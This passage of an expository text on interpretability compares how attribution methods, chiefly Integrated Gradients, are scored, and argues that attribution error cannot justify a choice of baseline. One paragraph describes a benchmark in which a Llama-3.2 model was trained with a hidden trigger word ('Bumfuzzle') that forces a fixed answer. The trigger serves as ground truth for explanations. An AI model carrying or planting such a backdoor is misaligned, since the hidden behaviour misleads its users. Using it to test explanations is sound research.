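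Integrated Gradients had an error of zero on five of the six handmade models with exact answers. One of the five was meant to test features whose zero values are informative, such as a heart rate of zero. Lee and colleagues write that a method should ideally give such a feature a nonzero attribution. But by their definition its correct attribution is zero, because moving a feature from zero to zero changes nothing. A method can therefore score perfectly on this model while giving informative zeros no attribution, which is the failure the model was meant to detect.

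In models of logical AND and OR, every feature is either true or false, so no value is neutral. The benchmark compares an input that gives "true" with one whose features are all false, and an input that gives "false" with one whose features are all true. The baseline changes with the output, as it does on the view that a baseline specifies a comparison.

The benchmark's test for language models does not depend on a reference value. Lee and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.2 to answer with a particular Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", so an explanation of that answer should credit that word. They measured the credit on the trigger word relative to the positive credit on all the other words. Integrated Gradients scored −0.006 on one version of the model and 0.040 on another that responded to the trigger more reliably. Removing each word in turn scored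 0.078 and 1.000, respectively.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the straight path caused the poor results, because no meaningful inputs lie halfway between two words. They tried only one baseline, a blank or white-space token, so their results don't show whether the path or the baseline was responsible. A test of this kind could compare baselines fairly, since the trigger word is the right answer whichever baseline is used, but it would show only which baseline finds a single decisive word.

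Even when the features that determine the label are known, the model may rely on others. In another of the benchmark's tests, a network had to classify shapes on textured backgrounds, and attribution counted as correct if it fell on the shape. When each shape appeared equally often on every background, 95 per cent of the Integrated Gradients attribution fell on the shape. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, only 53 per cent did. The score fell because the network had learned to use the background, not because the explanation was worse.

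### Scoring by attribution error

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, propose to give up removal tests and agreement with human judgement. They argue that removing features destroys the relationships between them, which carry the information. They compare removal tests to asking who is responsible for a couple's child. Without the father there would be no child, so removing him would give him all the credit, although the mother is just as necessary.

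Instead, they measure the attribution error, which is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output that they are supposed to explain:

$$\text{error} = \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)\Big| .$$

They tested this on DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs and draws boxes around them. On 1,194 photographs, a method that multiplies features by a single gradient had an average error of 15.8 in explaining the class score. Integrated Gradients had an error of 2.7 when applied to features from an early stage of the network and 0.5 at a later stage, where the remaining calculation is closer to linear. On 5,000 photographs with the network VGG, Integrated Gradients had errors between 0.08 and 0.18, depending on the layer. The baseline was a black image in every test.

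The experiments also showed that the 2017 advice to choose a baseline with a near-zero score is hard to apply to DETR. The model draws boxes even on a black image, and box coordinates have no neutral value to aim for. Cui and Fan therefore choose the baseline based on the input alone and explain the resulting difference in output. They accept that users may choose any baseline, but prefer black because they think it best matches how people and models perceive images.

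Attribution error cannot support that preference. Completeness holds for every baseline, so Integrated Gradients always has zero error when the integral is computed exactly. Any measured error comes from replacing the integral with a finite sum, and it depends on how much the gradient changes along the path. The table shows this for the pay example, $F = x_1x_2$ at two hours and a wage of 3, using ten steps.

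| Baseline (hours, wage) | Exact credit to hours | Exact credit to wage | Error with ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three baselines tie for the lowest error. One assigns all the credit to the wage, one assigns it all to the hours, and the third is the input itself, which assigns no credit to anything. Choosing a baseline by attribution error would therefore favor baselines close to the input, where there is little left to explain.

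Baselines with equally small errors can divide the credit very differently in a real network too. Arras and colleagues kept the error below 1 per cent for every explanation they scored, yet 27 per cent of the credit went to the right object with the black baseline and 71 per cent with the grey one.

The measure has the same weakness when the baseline is fixed. Dividing the change in output equally among all the pixels, without looking at the network, gives an error of exactly zero. Cui and Fan (2026) repeat the proposal in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* and describe a less artificial case. Some transformers collect information from the whole image in an extra token. If a user applies Integrated Gradients at an intermediate layer, part of the credit goes to that token, and there is no straightforward way to redistribute it to the parts of the image the information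 came from. The total is correct, but the user does not know which parts of the image the network relied on.
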